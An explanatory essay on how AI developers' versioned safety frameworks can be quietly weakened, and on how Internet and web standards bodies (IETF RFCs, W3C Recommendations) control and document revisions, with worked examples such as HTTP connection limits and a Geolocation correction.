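# Versioned public policy documents and the credibility of AI safety commitments

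## What a versioned safety policy is and what makes its promises credible

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its most capable models for catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons, and how it will respond if the tests find one. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Twelve developers have published one. Most of the documents carry a version number or a date, and the company can replace its own text. California and the European Union now attach legal duties to such revisions, though developers still largely choose the wording. Anyone who wants to rely on a promise in a framework must therefore judge both whether the company will do what the current version requires and whether the next version will still require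 it.

### What a framework contains

Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), by Holden Karnofsky, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 and joined Anthropic in 2025.

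Karnofsky's worked example starts from a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers a response. In this case the threshold is the ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer then has to find out whether a model has reached it. Nobody can run the obvious experiment, in which novices get the model and some basic equipment and try to build the weapon. Researchers can set similar laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in, but that is slow and expensive, so most evaluations use tests that are easier than the real task. A model that fails an easy test is probably a long way from the threshold, but one that passes may be close or may have memorised similar questions. Karnofsky suggests that developers leave a buffer by acting once the tests suggest that the threshold is near.

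Acting requires two kinds of safeguard. The released model has to withhold the dangerous advice even from a determined user who tries to trick it. The developer also has to store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) where a terrorist group is very unlikely to get them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even store it, so in practice it would have to pause development as its models approached the threshold.

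Real frameworks follow the pattern unevenly. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked the twelve frameworks in place at the end of 2025 for nine elements. All twelve describe safeguards on deployment, and eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine state conditions for halting deployment. All twelve provide for updating the policy itself, but four state no conditions for halting development.

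### How the practice spread

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with a beta version that December. Google DeepMind published its own on 17 May 2024. Four days later, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), those without a framework agreed to publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The signatories also agreed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

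*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how the frameworks have changed, gives the dates of the rest. The South Korean company Naver published its framework in June 2024, and the coding start-up Magic published in July. Seven more companies published in February 2025, around the deadline: Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere, the Emirati company G42, and xAI, whose document was a draft. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI point out that many companies modelled their frameworks on the one Anthropic wrote for its own use in 2023, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the EU built on those frameworks too.

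### One sentence in two versions

The vocabulary for describing revisions is easiest to learn from an example. Suppose that an invented developer publishes version 1.0 of its framework with this sentence:

> We will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons before we release it, and we will publish the results.

A year later version 1.1 reads:

> Before release, we will test whether each of our most capable new models can help someone make biological weapons, and we may publish a summary of the results.

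Each version of a policy has a number or date that distinguishes it from earlier and later ones. A commitment, in Zhu's usage, is a statement in which the developer binds itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" down to "may". A sentence that promises both to test and to publish therefore holds two commitments. A change to a commitment is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its trigger, who is responsible, how strongly it binds, how much the developer discloses, or what follows from a result; any other change is one of wording.

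| Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| "every new model" | "each of our most capable new models" | Material: narrower scope |
| "help make" | "assist in making" | Wording only |
| "we will publish" | "we may publish" | Material: weaker obligation |
| "the results" | "a summary of the results" | Material: less disclosure |

The wording that introduces a list can determine whether dropping an item from it is a material change. Zhu treats a list that begins with "including" as part of the rule, so dropping an item is material, but treats a list that begins with "for example" as only an illustration.

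A developer's revision account is what it publishes about a revision. It may be a blog post, a changelog that lists the changes, or a redline, which is a copy of the document with every insertion and deletion marked. A redline of version 1.1 would show all the edits in the table but leave the reader to work out which ones matter. A changelog includes only what its writer thought worth listing. If the invented developer's changelog has one entry, "Clarified our testing commitments", both commitments have undergone a silent change, which is a material change that the revision account does not identify. A silent change is not necessarily deceptive, since the person who wrote the entry may have believed it was accurate.

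A changelog entry can acknowledge a change without fully describing it. "Updated the range of models we test" would help a careful reader find the right sentence but would not show whether the range had grown or shrunk. A harmless real case is the UK government's web page for the Seoul commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which has a changelog of two entries. The February 2025 entry records that "additional organisations" had joined, which gives the direction of the change but no names, so a reader who wants those has to compare the lists.

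A developer can also change the file at the same address without changing the version label. Two people can then have different documents with the same label, and neither has any reason to suspect it.

### Broken, reinterpreted, amended

A company breaks a promise when it leaves the text unchanged but does something else. To show this, a critic only has to compare the text with what happened. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2025) cites reporting by the journalist Shakeel Hashim that Google violated its 2023 commitment to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases". The Seoul deadline offers another test. METR's December 2025 list includes ten of the original sixteen signatories; IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu are missing.

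Reinterpretation, in which the company keeps the words but changes what it takes them to mean, is harder to identify. Google's sentence leaves room for this, since a developer could argue that a given model is not "significant", or that an early preview is not a "public release". The ambiguity can also be unintentional. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky recalls confusion over the security standard that Anthropic had set itself for models above a certain threshold. Some people thought it covered theft by sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights, while others thought it was less demanding. Outsiders can still argue for the ordinary meaning of the words, because the text has not changed.

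Amending a promise and then keeping to the new wording is the hardest failure to object to, because the company has not violated any sentence in force. If the old version also allowed for updates, as all twelve frameworks do, the company can say that the amendment itself followed the rules. The critic is left arguing that the change was unwise, or that readers had a right to expect the old sentence to survive, and both are harder to show than a breach. Objecting also gets harder over time. As Zhu notes, an auditor who starts from the current text accepts every earlier silent change as part of the baseline.

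People who knew Anthropic's policy well had this argument in February 2026, when the company dropped its commitment to pause. Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that a company has not committed to pausing under some condition if it "can simply change the commitment any time". Another critic had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned, but never to remove the if-then structure, and called the change a broken promise. Karnofsky answered that people should expect a completely new kind of risk policy to change dramatically. They disagreed about how much a power to amend allows, which the published text had not settled.

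### Where credibility comes from

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as credible when other actors believe that whoever made it will follow through. Much of the theory about what could justify that belief comes from the study of war. After 1945 the United States had to convince its adversaries that it would fight for distant interests. Reiter's *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (2025) traces the conceptual answer to the economist Thomas Schelling: a state gains credibility by tying its own hands, so that it cannot easily back out.

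*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1997), distinguishes two ways leaders can signal their intentions. They tie their hands when they ensure that they will suffer later if they fail to follow through, for instance by making a threat so publicly that voters would punish a retreat. They sink costs when they bear the cost up front, for instance by mobilising troops. In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this raises the risk of war. Fearon acknowledges as a puzzle that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to apply in every real crisis.

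CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). The paper classes public commitments to test and evaluate models as tying hands, and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs. It also includes costs paid in instalments, such as years of verification, and costs the sender can recover over time. A safety framework is mostly a case of tying hands. Writing and publishing one is cheap compared with training a frontier model, so its credibility has to come from the consequences the developer would face for backing down.

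For that to work, outsiders must be able to see whether the company is keeping the promise. Voters will not punish a leader for a retreat they cannot see, and customers and regulators will not punish a company for one either. Some promises are easier to check than others. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) describes eight commitments that the White House secured from fifteen companies in 2023. One was to report publicly on capabilities and safety, and anyone can look for the reports. Another included empowering the companies' internal trust and safety teams, which is much harder to judge from outside.

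Breaking the promise must also carry a penalty, and somebody has to be willing to impose it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a race in which developers can agree beforehand to play safe. Some players agree only to exploit those who mean it. Others punish the cheats, which slows them down in the race. Real critics of AI companies face a similar problem, because a customer who leaves over a weakened policy must give up a product and an employee who resigns gives up a job.

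The last condition is that the promiser cannot release itself alone, and safety frameworks are weakest on this one. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes "soft" commitment devices, which change incentives, as a penalty does, from "hard" ones, which remove options, as burning one's boats does. It also separates devices that need only one party from those, such as contracts, that need the consent of several. An if-then commitment in a safety framework is soft, unilateral and conditional. Unilateral conditional commitments are typically much harder to construct, because they bind the promiser to a more complicated pattern of behaviour. The developer can also amend the framework. Fearon's leader has to back down in front of the audience that heard the threat, whereas a developer can change the text before doing what the old version ruled out, so that the promise is no longer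 in force when it acts.

### When quiet weakening pays

A small piece of arithmetic shows which of these conditions versioning can help with. Suppose a developer is thinking of weakening a commitment without announcing it. Let B be the benefit to the company, p the chance that outsiders notice, and C the cost to the company if they do. On average, the quiet weakening pays when

B > p × C.

The numbers below are invented and the units do not matter.

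| Situation | B | p | C | p × C | Average result for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old versions hard to find, no changelog | 10 | 0.2 | 40 | 8 | Gains 2 |
| Every version and a redline published | 10 | 0.9 | 40 | 36 | Loses 26 |
| Same records, but little penalty | 10 | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | Gains 1 |

Version numbers, archives and redlines raise p, the chance of being noticed, but don't change C. In the second row, the increase in p is enough to turn staying silent from a net gain into a net loss. The break-even value of p is B divided by C, which is 0.25 when C is 40 and 1 when C is 10. In the last row, therefore, even certain detection would only make the company break even. A perfect record of changes won't protect a commitment if people don't much mind that it has become weaker.

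The benefit of weakening a commitment can also grow. CDT argues that more capable models may earn more revenue, so a company loses more whenever a commitment to transparency delays a release. A commitment can therefore become harder to keep at about the time it starts to matter. If B is 40 in the second row, the company again gains more than it loses by weakening the policy, even though every version is still public.

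The model leaves out an option real developers have: they can weaken the commitment openly. A company probably loses less by announcing the change than by being caught making it quietly. Suppose an announcement brings a certain loss of 9. When p is 0.2, silence is slightly better, with an expected loss of 8. When p is 0.9, the expected loss from silence is 36, so the company does better to announce. It still weakens the commitment, because the benefit of 10 exceeds the loss of 9. Good records may therefore affect how companies weaken their promises more than whether they do. This helps readers, who can respond to a change they know about, but it doesn't make the promise firm.

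### The case for policies that can change

Weakening a safety commitment is sometimes a correction. Developers write capability thresholds before anyone has built a model that reaches them, and before researchers agree on how to test for them. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that one of its models posed little risk of helping people make weapons. More than nine months later, after considerable work that included a randomised controlled trial, Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He concluded that it had been a mistake to imagine a single line that a model would visibly cross. Any policy built around such a line needs revising.

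Karnofsky calls rigid commitments a "double-edged sword" because they make it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if it foresaw the future well, but harder to do the right thing if it did not. Staff who must carry out a safeguard they find unreasonable may follow its letter but neglect its purpose, and may come to resent safety work in general. An unworkable threshold can also distort testing. Williams and Freund write that under Anthropic's earlier policy, crossing a threshold would bring very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed it. They would rather have a developer be honest about its constraints than retain commitments it will not follow in practice. If nobody can amend a policy, the company may stop following it while leaving the text in place, and readers would be worse informed than if the company had changed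 it.

Karnofsky was defending his own work for his own employer, which is a reason for some caution. Williams and Freund were not, and they reached much the same view after a first reaction that was "rather negative". The argument establishes that some power to amend is necessary, but not how wide that power should be. METR's original proposal for such policies, which Karnofsky quotes, included a narrower power for the case where less careful rivals race ahead. A developer could write in an escape clause, but on invoking it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Unlike a general right to revise, such a clause states in advance when the company may depart from its commitments and what it must then tell others.

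Karnofsky writes that these policies were meant to force companies to prepare, and that they did not need to be ironclad to do so because the embarrassment of falling short of a published standard would be enough. But a company that can lower the standard before falling short can avoid much of that embarrassment, unless lowering it is also embarrassing. His rule for revisions is that "it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons", and he asks readers to judge each change on its merits. Readers can only do this if they know which commitments changed and whether they became stricter or weaker.

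## Internet standards: published texts that are replaced and never rewritten

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is an open body of engineers that writes many of the Internet's technical standards, including those for web traffic and email. It publishes them in a numbered series called Requests for Comments, or RFCs, which began in 1969. An RFC's number and wording never change. To change a standard, the IETF publishes a new RFC with its own number and leaves the old one in place, so anyone can still read what a requirement used to be.

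The IETF cannot make anyone follow its standards. Companies adopt them because their products have to work with other people's. If the text of a numbered standard could change, two companies could follow different versions under the same number and find that their products did not work together.

### Numbers and labels

*The Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996), published as RFC 2026, set out rules that still govern most of how Internet standards are made. Under these rules, each distinct version of a standard becomes a separate RFC, so even an urgent correction of a typing error means republishing the text under a new number. This makes errors hard to correct. One sentence in RFC 2026 itself lost some words before publication and still reads, thirty years later, "These RFCs form the specification has been adopted as a BCP".

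The first page of a new RFC lists any earlier RFCs that it "Obsoletes" or "Updates". "Obsoletes" means that it replaces the older document. "Updates" means that it changes or adds to the older document, so a reader needs both. *RFC Editor Model (Version 3)* (Hoffman and Rossi, February 2026), which revised the rules for publishing RFCs, obsoletes one RFC and updates eleven others. The labels in the text refer only to earlier RFCs, since nobody adds a notice to the older file. The IETF's websites show the reverse links, "Obsoleted by" and "Updated by", alongside the documents.

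### How an amendment goes through

An engineer who wants to loosen a requirement in an existing standard starts by posting a draft of the new text on the IETF's public document site. The site keeps each successive draft under its own number and can show the differences between any two, so readers can see what changed at every stage, whatever the engineer says about it. The draft has to stay public for at least two weeks before anyone can recommend it for approval.

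A working group, which anyone can join, then discusses the draft on a publicly archived mailing list. Bradner's rules also require minutes of meetings and bar confidential contributions. Once the chairs judge that the group broadly agrees, they send the draft to an Area Director, one of the managers who make up the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG).

The steering group announces a Last Call to the whole IETF and accepts comments from anyone. The comment period is at least two weeks, or four if the draft did not come from a working group. A 2011 amendment also requires four weeks before a specification can rise from Proposed Standard, the entry level, to full Internet Standard. Together, the two-week minimums mean that even the fastest amendment spends four weeks in public before the steering group can decide on it. The steering group then considers the comments and the draft's technical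 quality and clarity, and announces its decision by email. If it approves the draft, the draft gets its RFC number.

Even a small amendment to an established Internet Standard must go through the full process "as if it were a completely new specification". The steering group can waive some rules for a particular document, but it must publish its reasons and hold a Last Call of at least four weeks on the waiver. A waiver cannot shorten a waiting period, skip the Last Call or remove the right of appeal. The IETF can permanently amend these protections only through the same open procedure. A working group therefore cannot release itself on its own from a requirement it regrets, whereas an AI developer usually can.

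### Rough consensus and appeals

Working groups decide by rough consensus, which the chairs judge mainly by whether the group has dealt with the objections, not by counting votes. Pete Resnick's memo *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (2014) explains that a group must address every objection but need not accommodate it. If one engineer shows that a change would break existing software and nobody has an answer, the chairs should not declare consensus, however many people want the change. They can declare it over the objections of a hundred people if none of them has a sound technical reason.

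The working group rules of 1998 also include a rule of thumb that 51 per cent is too little for rough consensus and 99 per cent is more than enough. In July 2026 a group revising those rules agreed to drop the figures. According to the IETF's minutes (2026), Colin Perkins pointed out that even a 99 per cent majority cannot override a valid, unresolved technical objection. Others complained that "rules lawyers" exploited the rule of thumb.

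No ordinary participant has a veto, but anyone with a good enough argument can delay a change until somebody answers it. Under the steering group's voting procedure, a single Area Director can block a document by entering a "Discuss" position, with public reasons, until the authors resolve the problem or the other members override the block. The process depends on the chairs and the steering group judging honestly whether an objection has been answered.

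A participant who thinks a decision is wrong can appeal within two months of the decision becoming public. A dispute in a working group goes first to its chairs, then to the Area Director, then to the steering group, and finally to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a separate committee. If the complaint is about a steering group decision, the steering group reconsiders it first. The IAB can then annul the decision, which restores the earlier position, but it cannot substitute its own decision.

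The bodies that hear appeals also set the procedure for them. In October 2025 the IESG (2025) used this discretion to require that an appeal name the decision, the grounds and the remedy sought. It refuses to process any appeal containing a legal claim and sends it to the IETF's administrative company instead. It must publicly record that it received the appeal and why it refused it, and the refusal can itself be appealed. *Requiring Support for Appeals*, an individual proposal of July 2026, would also require appellants to have a supporter with an active IETF background. That might reduce abuse, but it would be hardest on outsiders, who are the least likely to know such a person.

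### Errata and reissued files

Small mistakes are too common to justify a new RFC each time, so the publishers also keep a public list of errata. Anyone can report an error. For an IETF document, an Area Director or their delegate verifies the report, rejects it or holds it for the next revision. An erratum can correct words that fail to express what the IETF agreed, but it cannot change what was agreed because it does not go through a Last Call. The RFC itself stays the same, so a programmer who works from a saved copy may build the mistake into a product even after an Area Director has verified the correction.

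Until 2025 the policy for the series was "Once published, RFC Series documents are not changed." *RFC Formats and Versions* (RFC 9720, by Hoffman and Flanagan) replaced that policy in January 2025. Publishers may now reissue an RFC, but must preserve its meaning "to the greatest extent possible". The reason is mostly technical. Since 2019 the master copy of each new RFC has been a file in XML, a markup language, from which software produces the web page, the plain text and the PDF. The publishers may need to repair faulty markup, or to regenerate the files when the software changes.

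The markup and appearance of a reissued RFC may differ from the original, but its technical requirements should not. The RFC Production Center, which edits and publishes the series, must keep a public record of each reissue, with a short reason for it. It must also keep the earlier files, with their dates, and make them available in the same way as the current ones.

Such a replacement can be small. In July 2025, the RFC Production Center mistakenly posted files for RFC 9796 that had not gone through the last automated preparation step. It replaced them and publicly announced what had happened, adding that there was "no difference in the semantic content".

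Reissuing still brings some of the danger that a text will change while its label stays the same. Hoffman and Flanagan acknowledge that an editing error could alter a standard by accident. For updates to the markup language, their policy requires the publishers to consider and limit that risk, but not to eliminate it. The main protection is the archive of old files, which lets readers check whether the text has changed.

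The new policy is weaker than the old one, but the people proposing it made this easy to see. The RFC Series Approval Board's *Extended Community Call for Comments* said the draft would allow changes to "the XML of RFCs that have already been published". RFC 9720 prints the old sentence and its replacement one after the other. Hoffman and Rossi did the same in 2026 when they moved the rule into its current document.

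### Words with a fixed strength

Someone comparing two versions also needs to know which changes of wording matter. In ordinary English, "should" can express anything from an order to a mild preference. In 1997 Bradner gave the common verbs of obligation fixed meanings in another document, RFC 2119:

| Key word | Equivalents | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| MUST | REQUIRED, SHALL | An absolute requirement |
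| SHOULD | RECOMMENDED | Do this unless there is a valid reason not to, after weighing the consequences |
| MAY | OPTIONAL | Free choice, though products with and without the feature must still work together |

In 2017 Barry Leiba's RFC 8174 clarified that the words have these meanings only when written in all capitals. Authors who use them this way include a standard clause saying so near the start of the document.

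If an engineer changes MUST to SHOULD, a product that used to violate the standard may now comply with it. Reviewers can find this technical change by looking for the capitals. When an AI developer's policy uses ordinary verbs, the same softening is easier to mistake for a change of style.

Even with the key words, a company that ignores a SHOULD decides for itself whether its reason was good enough. An author can also weaken a MUST without removing it, by narrowing the cases to which it applies.

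### HTTP from 1997 to 2022

HTTP is the protocol that browsers use to request web pages. The IETF has replaced its specification of version 1.1 three times, and the later documents list what changed.

| Date | RFCs | HTTP/1.1 text they replaced | Account of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1997 | 2068 | None: first IETF standard for HTTP/1.1 | Not applicable |
| June 1999 | 2616 | 2068 | Section headed "Changes from RFC 2068" |
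| June 2014 | 7230 to 7235 | 2616 | An appendix in each of the six documents |
| June 2022 | 9110 to 9112 | 7230 to 7235 | Appendices arranged by the RFC replaced |

These lists are revision accounts, and they matter most when the authors have rearranged the text. In 2014 the authors split one long document into six. In 2022 they reorganised the material again, separating the rules common to all versions of HTTP from those for caching and for the message format of version 1.1. A redline of either reorganisation would mark so much moved text that a reader could easily miss a changed requirement.

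The limit on browser connections can be followed through the whole chain. The 1997 text said that a browser SHOULD keep at most two connections open to any one server. The 1999 text said that it SHOULD NOT keep more than two, which changed only the wording. Web pages then filled with images and scripts, and by 2009 both Firefox and Internet Explorer were opening six connections to fetch them faster. RFC 7230 removed the number in 2014. A browser now "ought to" limit its connections, and "ought to" is not one of the defined key words.

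This change materially weakened the recommendation, which the main browsers had already stopped following. The appendix to RFC 7230 lists the removal of the two-connection limit, and the main text explains that a fixed ceiling had proved impractical. The 2022 version keeps the looser rule, so comparing it only with the 2014 version would show no change on this point. But it also mentions that earlier versions had set a number, and the "Obsoletes" labels lead back to the documents that contain that number.

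The lists are not always so specific. RFC 2616 begins its list by admitting that RFC 2068 had often misused the key words, and that its own authors had gone through the text to correct them. Readers learn that the strength of some requirements may have changed, but not which ones or in what direction. To find out, they have to compare the two documents, which is possible because both are still available exactly as published.

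### Old texts and unclear labels

Keeping every old text available also means that people go on using outdated ones. Search results, textbooks and comments in software can lead readers to an RFC that the IETF has replaced. When the new HTTP documents appeared in 2014, Mark Nottingham, who chaired the working group, published a blog post titled "RFC2616 is Dead" and urged readers to delete their copies of the old specification. The web pages for old RFCs usually carry a notice of later changes, but the plain text files do not. For example, the plain text file of RFC 2026 names only the document it replaced, while an annotated copy lists fourteen later RFCs that update it and notes that errata exist.

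The word "Updates" is also a problem because the IETF has never agreed exactly what it means. Some authors use it for an amendment that everyone must follow, and others for an optional addition. RFC 9720 "updated" an earlier document by removing the rule that published RFCs never change. Hoffman and Rossi "updated" several others merely by changing the publishing body's name to its new one. Readers cannot tell from the label which kind of change to expect. The main web standards body, by contrast, sorts its changes into classes. Mirja Kuehlewind and Suresh Krishnan have proposed separate labels for amendments, extensions and looser connections. In mid-2025 Kuehlewind (2025) and others discussed whether a new working group could take up the question, but RFCs published in 2026 still use "Updates".

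Repeated updates also scatter the rules across documents. The IETF's current standards process is spread over eight RFCs. When the IESG proposed the new working group, it noted that more than twenty RFCs had updated RFC 2026 and its companion on working groups, and called the result "unwieldy". The group's main task is to merge the amendments into two documents. It may revise two procedural topics but is otherwise supposed to leave the rules unchanged.

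A merger like this makes it easy to change a rule unnoticed, since readers expect new wording but not new rules. In June 2026 the cryptographer D. J. Bernstein (2026) objected to one such change on the group's public mailing list. The existing rules require participants to resolve disagreements by "a process of open review and discussion". The draft called for open review and, "where appropriate", open discussion. It kept the sentence's "must", so a search for softened verbs would have missed the edit. Another participant, Eliot Lear, replied that RFC 2026 already allowed for the qualification. Bernstein answered that the passage concerned a different situation and did not contain "where appropriate".

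Four days later the editors posted a new draft. Salz and Bradner (2026) report in *2026bis update* that they had removed text that Bernstein had identified as going beyond the merger, and that the Area Director had agreed with him. At the July meeting, according to the IETF's minutes, the group decided to restore text on non-public discussion that the editors had deleted in response to Bernstein. Participants had reread RFC 2026 and concluded that it requires a public record of certain things but does not require every discussion to be public.

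The replacement was still a draft that month, so RFC 2026 remained in force during the dispute. The public drafts made the disputed words easy to find, but someone still had to read about thirty pages of procedure closely enough to notice them.

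## Web standards: graded changes and continuously edited texts

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) and the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG) write standards that web browsers follow. W3C is a membership organisation of companies, universities and other bodies, and calls its finished standards Recommendations. The WHATWG is a community overseen by the main browser makers, and maintains HTML, the language of web pages. Unlike an RFC, which never changes after publication, a web standard can keep its name while its text changes. W3C sorts changes by seriousness and asks for more review of the serious ones. The WHATWG edits its texts continuously and keeps a public copy of every edit.

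### Five classes of change

The November 2023 edition of W3C's Process Document (W3C, 2023) divided changes into five classes, and the current edition, in effect since 18 August 2025, keeps them.

| Class | What changes | What a working group needs in order to change a Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Markup, links or style sheets, but no text | A request to republish |
| 2 | Wording that does not affect what the standard requires | A group decision with no votes against; no technical review |
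| 3 | Requirements, without adding features | Public review, evidence that the change works in practice, and approval by W3C's staff and members |
| 4 | New features | As for class 3, but only if the Recommendation already allows additions |
| 5 | Entries in a registry, which is a table of agreed values | Whatever the registry's own rules require |

W3C calls classes 1 and 2 editorial and classes 3 and 4 substantive. A change is class 3 if it affects conformance, meaning that a browser that complied with the old text could fail to comply with the new one, or the reverse, or that the change settles a case that used to be unclear. If there is any doubt or disagreement about whether a change is editorial, the group cannot treat it as class 2.

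This test would catch the changes in the invented safety framework described earlier. A developer that tested only its most capable models would have violated version 1.0, which covered "every new model", but would comply with version 1.1. The edit is therefore class 3, however few words it changes. The classes do not distinguish changes that make a rule stricter from changes that make it looser.

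Under W3C's 2025 rules, a working group can approve editorial changes to a Recommendation by itself (Daoust, 2025, *Process 2025*). Substantive changes also need approval from W3C's staff and a review by the Advisory Committee, which has one representative from each member organisation.

The duty to describe changes depends on the type of change. A group that wants to advance or republish a mature specification must publicly document every new feature. If it has made other substantive changes, it must say so, but it only "should" give the details. W3C uses "must" and "should" as RFC 2119 defines them, so a group with a good enough reason could announce that it had made such changes without listing them.

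This difference was a compromise. Elika Etemad, a web standards editor who co-edits the Process Document and writes as fantasai (2019), explained that specialist reviewers felt strongly about being told of new features, while specification editors objected to spending so much effort documenting changes. The result suits people who review new technology, but it would serve readers of a safety framework badly because a developer usually weakens a commitment by altering an existing rule.

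### Deciding that an edit is only editorial

W3C has debated for years how far to trust a group's own judgement that an edit is harmless. Nevile (2013), in *What kind of changes can be "silently" made to a document*, raised the question with the people revising the W3C Process. One participant wanted to be able to replace an unstable reference in a published standard when the material it pointed to was sound, but Nevile was less sure. The group closed the issue three months later, after it had clarified the definitions of editorial and substantive changes but made no finer distinctions.

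The rules then alternated between looser and stricter. According to a summary that Carr quotes, a group could make editorial changes under the 2005 Process just by republishing the Recommendation, but from 2014 it had to take them through an extra stage of review. According to a 2016 email thread reproduced in Fournier (2016), this was because W3C doubted that anyone could tell without a review whether an editorial change really was editorial. W3C worried particularly about patents, because members promise free licences to any patents that a browser maker must use to follow the standard, and a change of wording might make another patent necessary.

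David Singer of Apple asked in the thread how many Advisory Committee members would open a document to check changes they believed were editorial, and whether they would know better than the working group. Jeff Jaffe, then W3C's chief executive, thought the certain loss of speed outweighed a tiny and theoretical patent risk. W3C later dropped the extra stage. Now a single vote against publication stops a group from using the short route, but this safeguard works only if someone in the group reads the edit and sees the problem.

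The 2025 edition sets stricter limits on edits to standards that no working group maintains. PPC Land's *W3C streamlines web standards process with major document updates* (2025) quotes its rule that W3C's staff must "avoid substantial rephrasing, even of non-normative examples and notes" when they make class 2 changes to these documents. Nobody can reliably tell whether a thorough rewrite has left every requirement unchanged, so the staff may make only obvious, limited fixes.

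### Dated addresses

Each version that W3C publishes has a web address containing its date, and a separate "latest version" address leads to the newest text. The top of the 2023 Process Document, for example, lists both addresses, along with six previous editions going back to 2017. Readers who follow a citation to a dated address can therefore find the text that was cited, even if W3C has since published a newer version.

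W3C can make limited repairs to a Recommendation without giving it a new address. Under the policy in W3C (2003), staff may fix markup, links and style sheets, update notices about the document's status, and change a person's name on request. They must leave the original publication date on the title page, add a "reprinting" date beside it, and keep the original file. They may not make any other change to the text, however small.

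However, a dated address identifies only the day, and a group can publish more than once a day. Automated notices from W3C (2024) show that its publishing system posted Geolocation, a standard that lets websites request a device's location, early on 15 June 2024 and again at the same address about twenty hours later. If the wording differed, this was a same-label replacement, in which new text appears under an old identifier, and a citation to the morning's text would now lead to the evening's.

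W3C gives readers more help when it revises the Process Document itself. Its *Call for wide review* (2025) linked to a frozen copy of the proposed rules, summarised the main changes, pointed to a full list, and supplied a comparison with the text in force. It allowed four weeks for comments and mentioned a much-discussed proposal, on removing elected officials, that was not in the draft. Readers short of time could use the summary, which anyone could check against the comparison.

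### Corrections inside a published standard

A working group that finds a mistake in a Recommendation can publish a candidate correction, which marks the proposed wording in the document beside the existing text. The existing text remains in force, but browser makers can see the change the group wants before anyone has formally agreed to it.

To adopt the correction, the group asks for a Last Call, and the candidate correction becomes a proposed correction. The announcement goes to the public as well as the members, and it must identify each amendment under review and allow at least 60 days for comments. If the group changes a proposed correction in response to comments, it must hold another Last Call on the new wording. The group must also show that the correction works in real products.

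In uncontroversial cases, the group can skip the final review meeting. Among other conditions, two products from different makers must pass tests of the changes. The group must provide written evidence, which W3C keeps public permanently. If a member's representative or someone on the staff later doubts the evidence, they can ask for the skipped review, and W3C may restore the previous version.

New features go through the same steps, first as candidate additions and then as proposed additions. A group can add features this way only if the Recommendation stated from the start that it would allow them; otherwise the group has to start a new document. This limit lets outsiders rely on a Recommendation to keep a stable set of features.

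### From NaN to null

A small correction to the Geolocation standard shows how long the process can take. A website can ask for a device's heading, the direction in which it is travelling. As the editor Grant (2020) explained, heading is undefined for a device that is not moving, and the standard used to require browsers to return NaN ("not a number") in that case. But JSON, a common text format for exchanging data, cannot represent NaN, and somebody asked how the standard should handle this when converting a location to JSON.

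Grant proposed returning "null", the usual value for missing data. A W3C (2024) digest of activity in its public repositories, sent on 20 August 2024, lists Grant's correction as submitted and merged, and the question about JSON as closed. The correction was in the group's working text but not yet in force. It was clearly substantive, because a browser that followed the old rule by returning NaN would break the new one.

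A year later, in August 2025, the group asked W3C's accessibility reviewers to look at all the amendments to Geolocation since 2022 (W3C, 2025). W3C's architecture group also reviewed the amendments and closed its review as satisfied on 9 October (W3C, *WG Revision*, 2025). Christian Liebel, a member of the architecture group, called the amendments minor and noted that in some respects they reflected how browsers already behaved.

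W3C opened the Last Call on 28 October and invited comments until 28 December. Its notice, *Recommendation* (2025), lists eight additions and corrections, including "Use null instead of NaN when stationary". On 10 March 2026, Caceres (2026) proposed on behalf of the chairs and staff that the amendments be adopted unless someone objected by 18 March. PPC Land's *W3C updates Geolocation API standard* (2026) dates the new Recommendation to 24 March, nineteen months after Grant's correction entered the working text. A browser test indexed by Searchfox now checks that a stationary device returns null.

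Someone who wants to reconstruct the change to this one value can find the old rule and the reason for it, the person who changed it, the problem that prompted the change, the reviews and the date of adoption. Producing this record also took a lot of work. When Sporny (2021) prepared proposed corrections to another standard, marking them up by hand took 12 hours and three attempts to understand what W3C's staff wanted.

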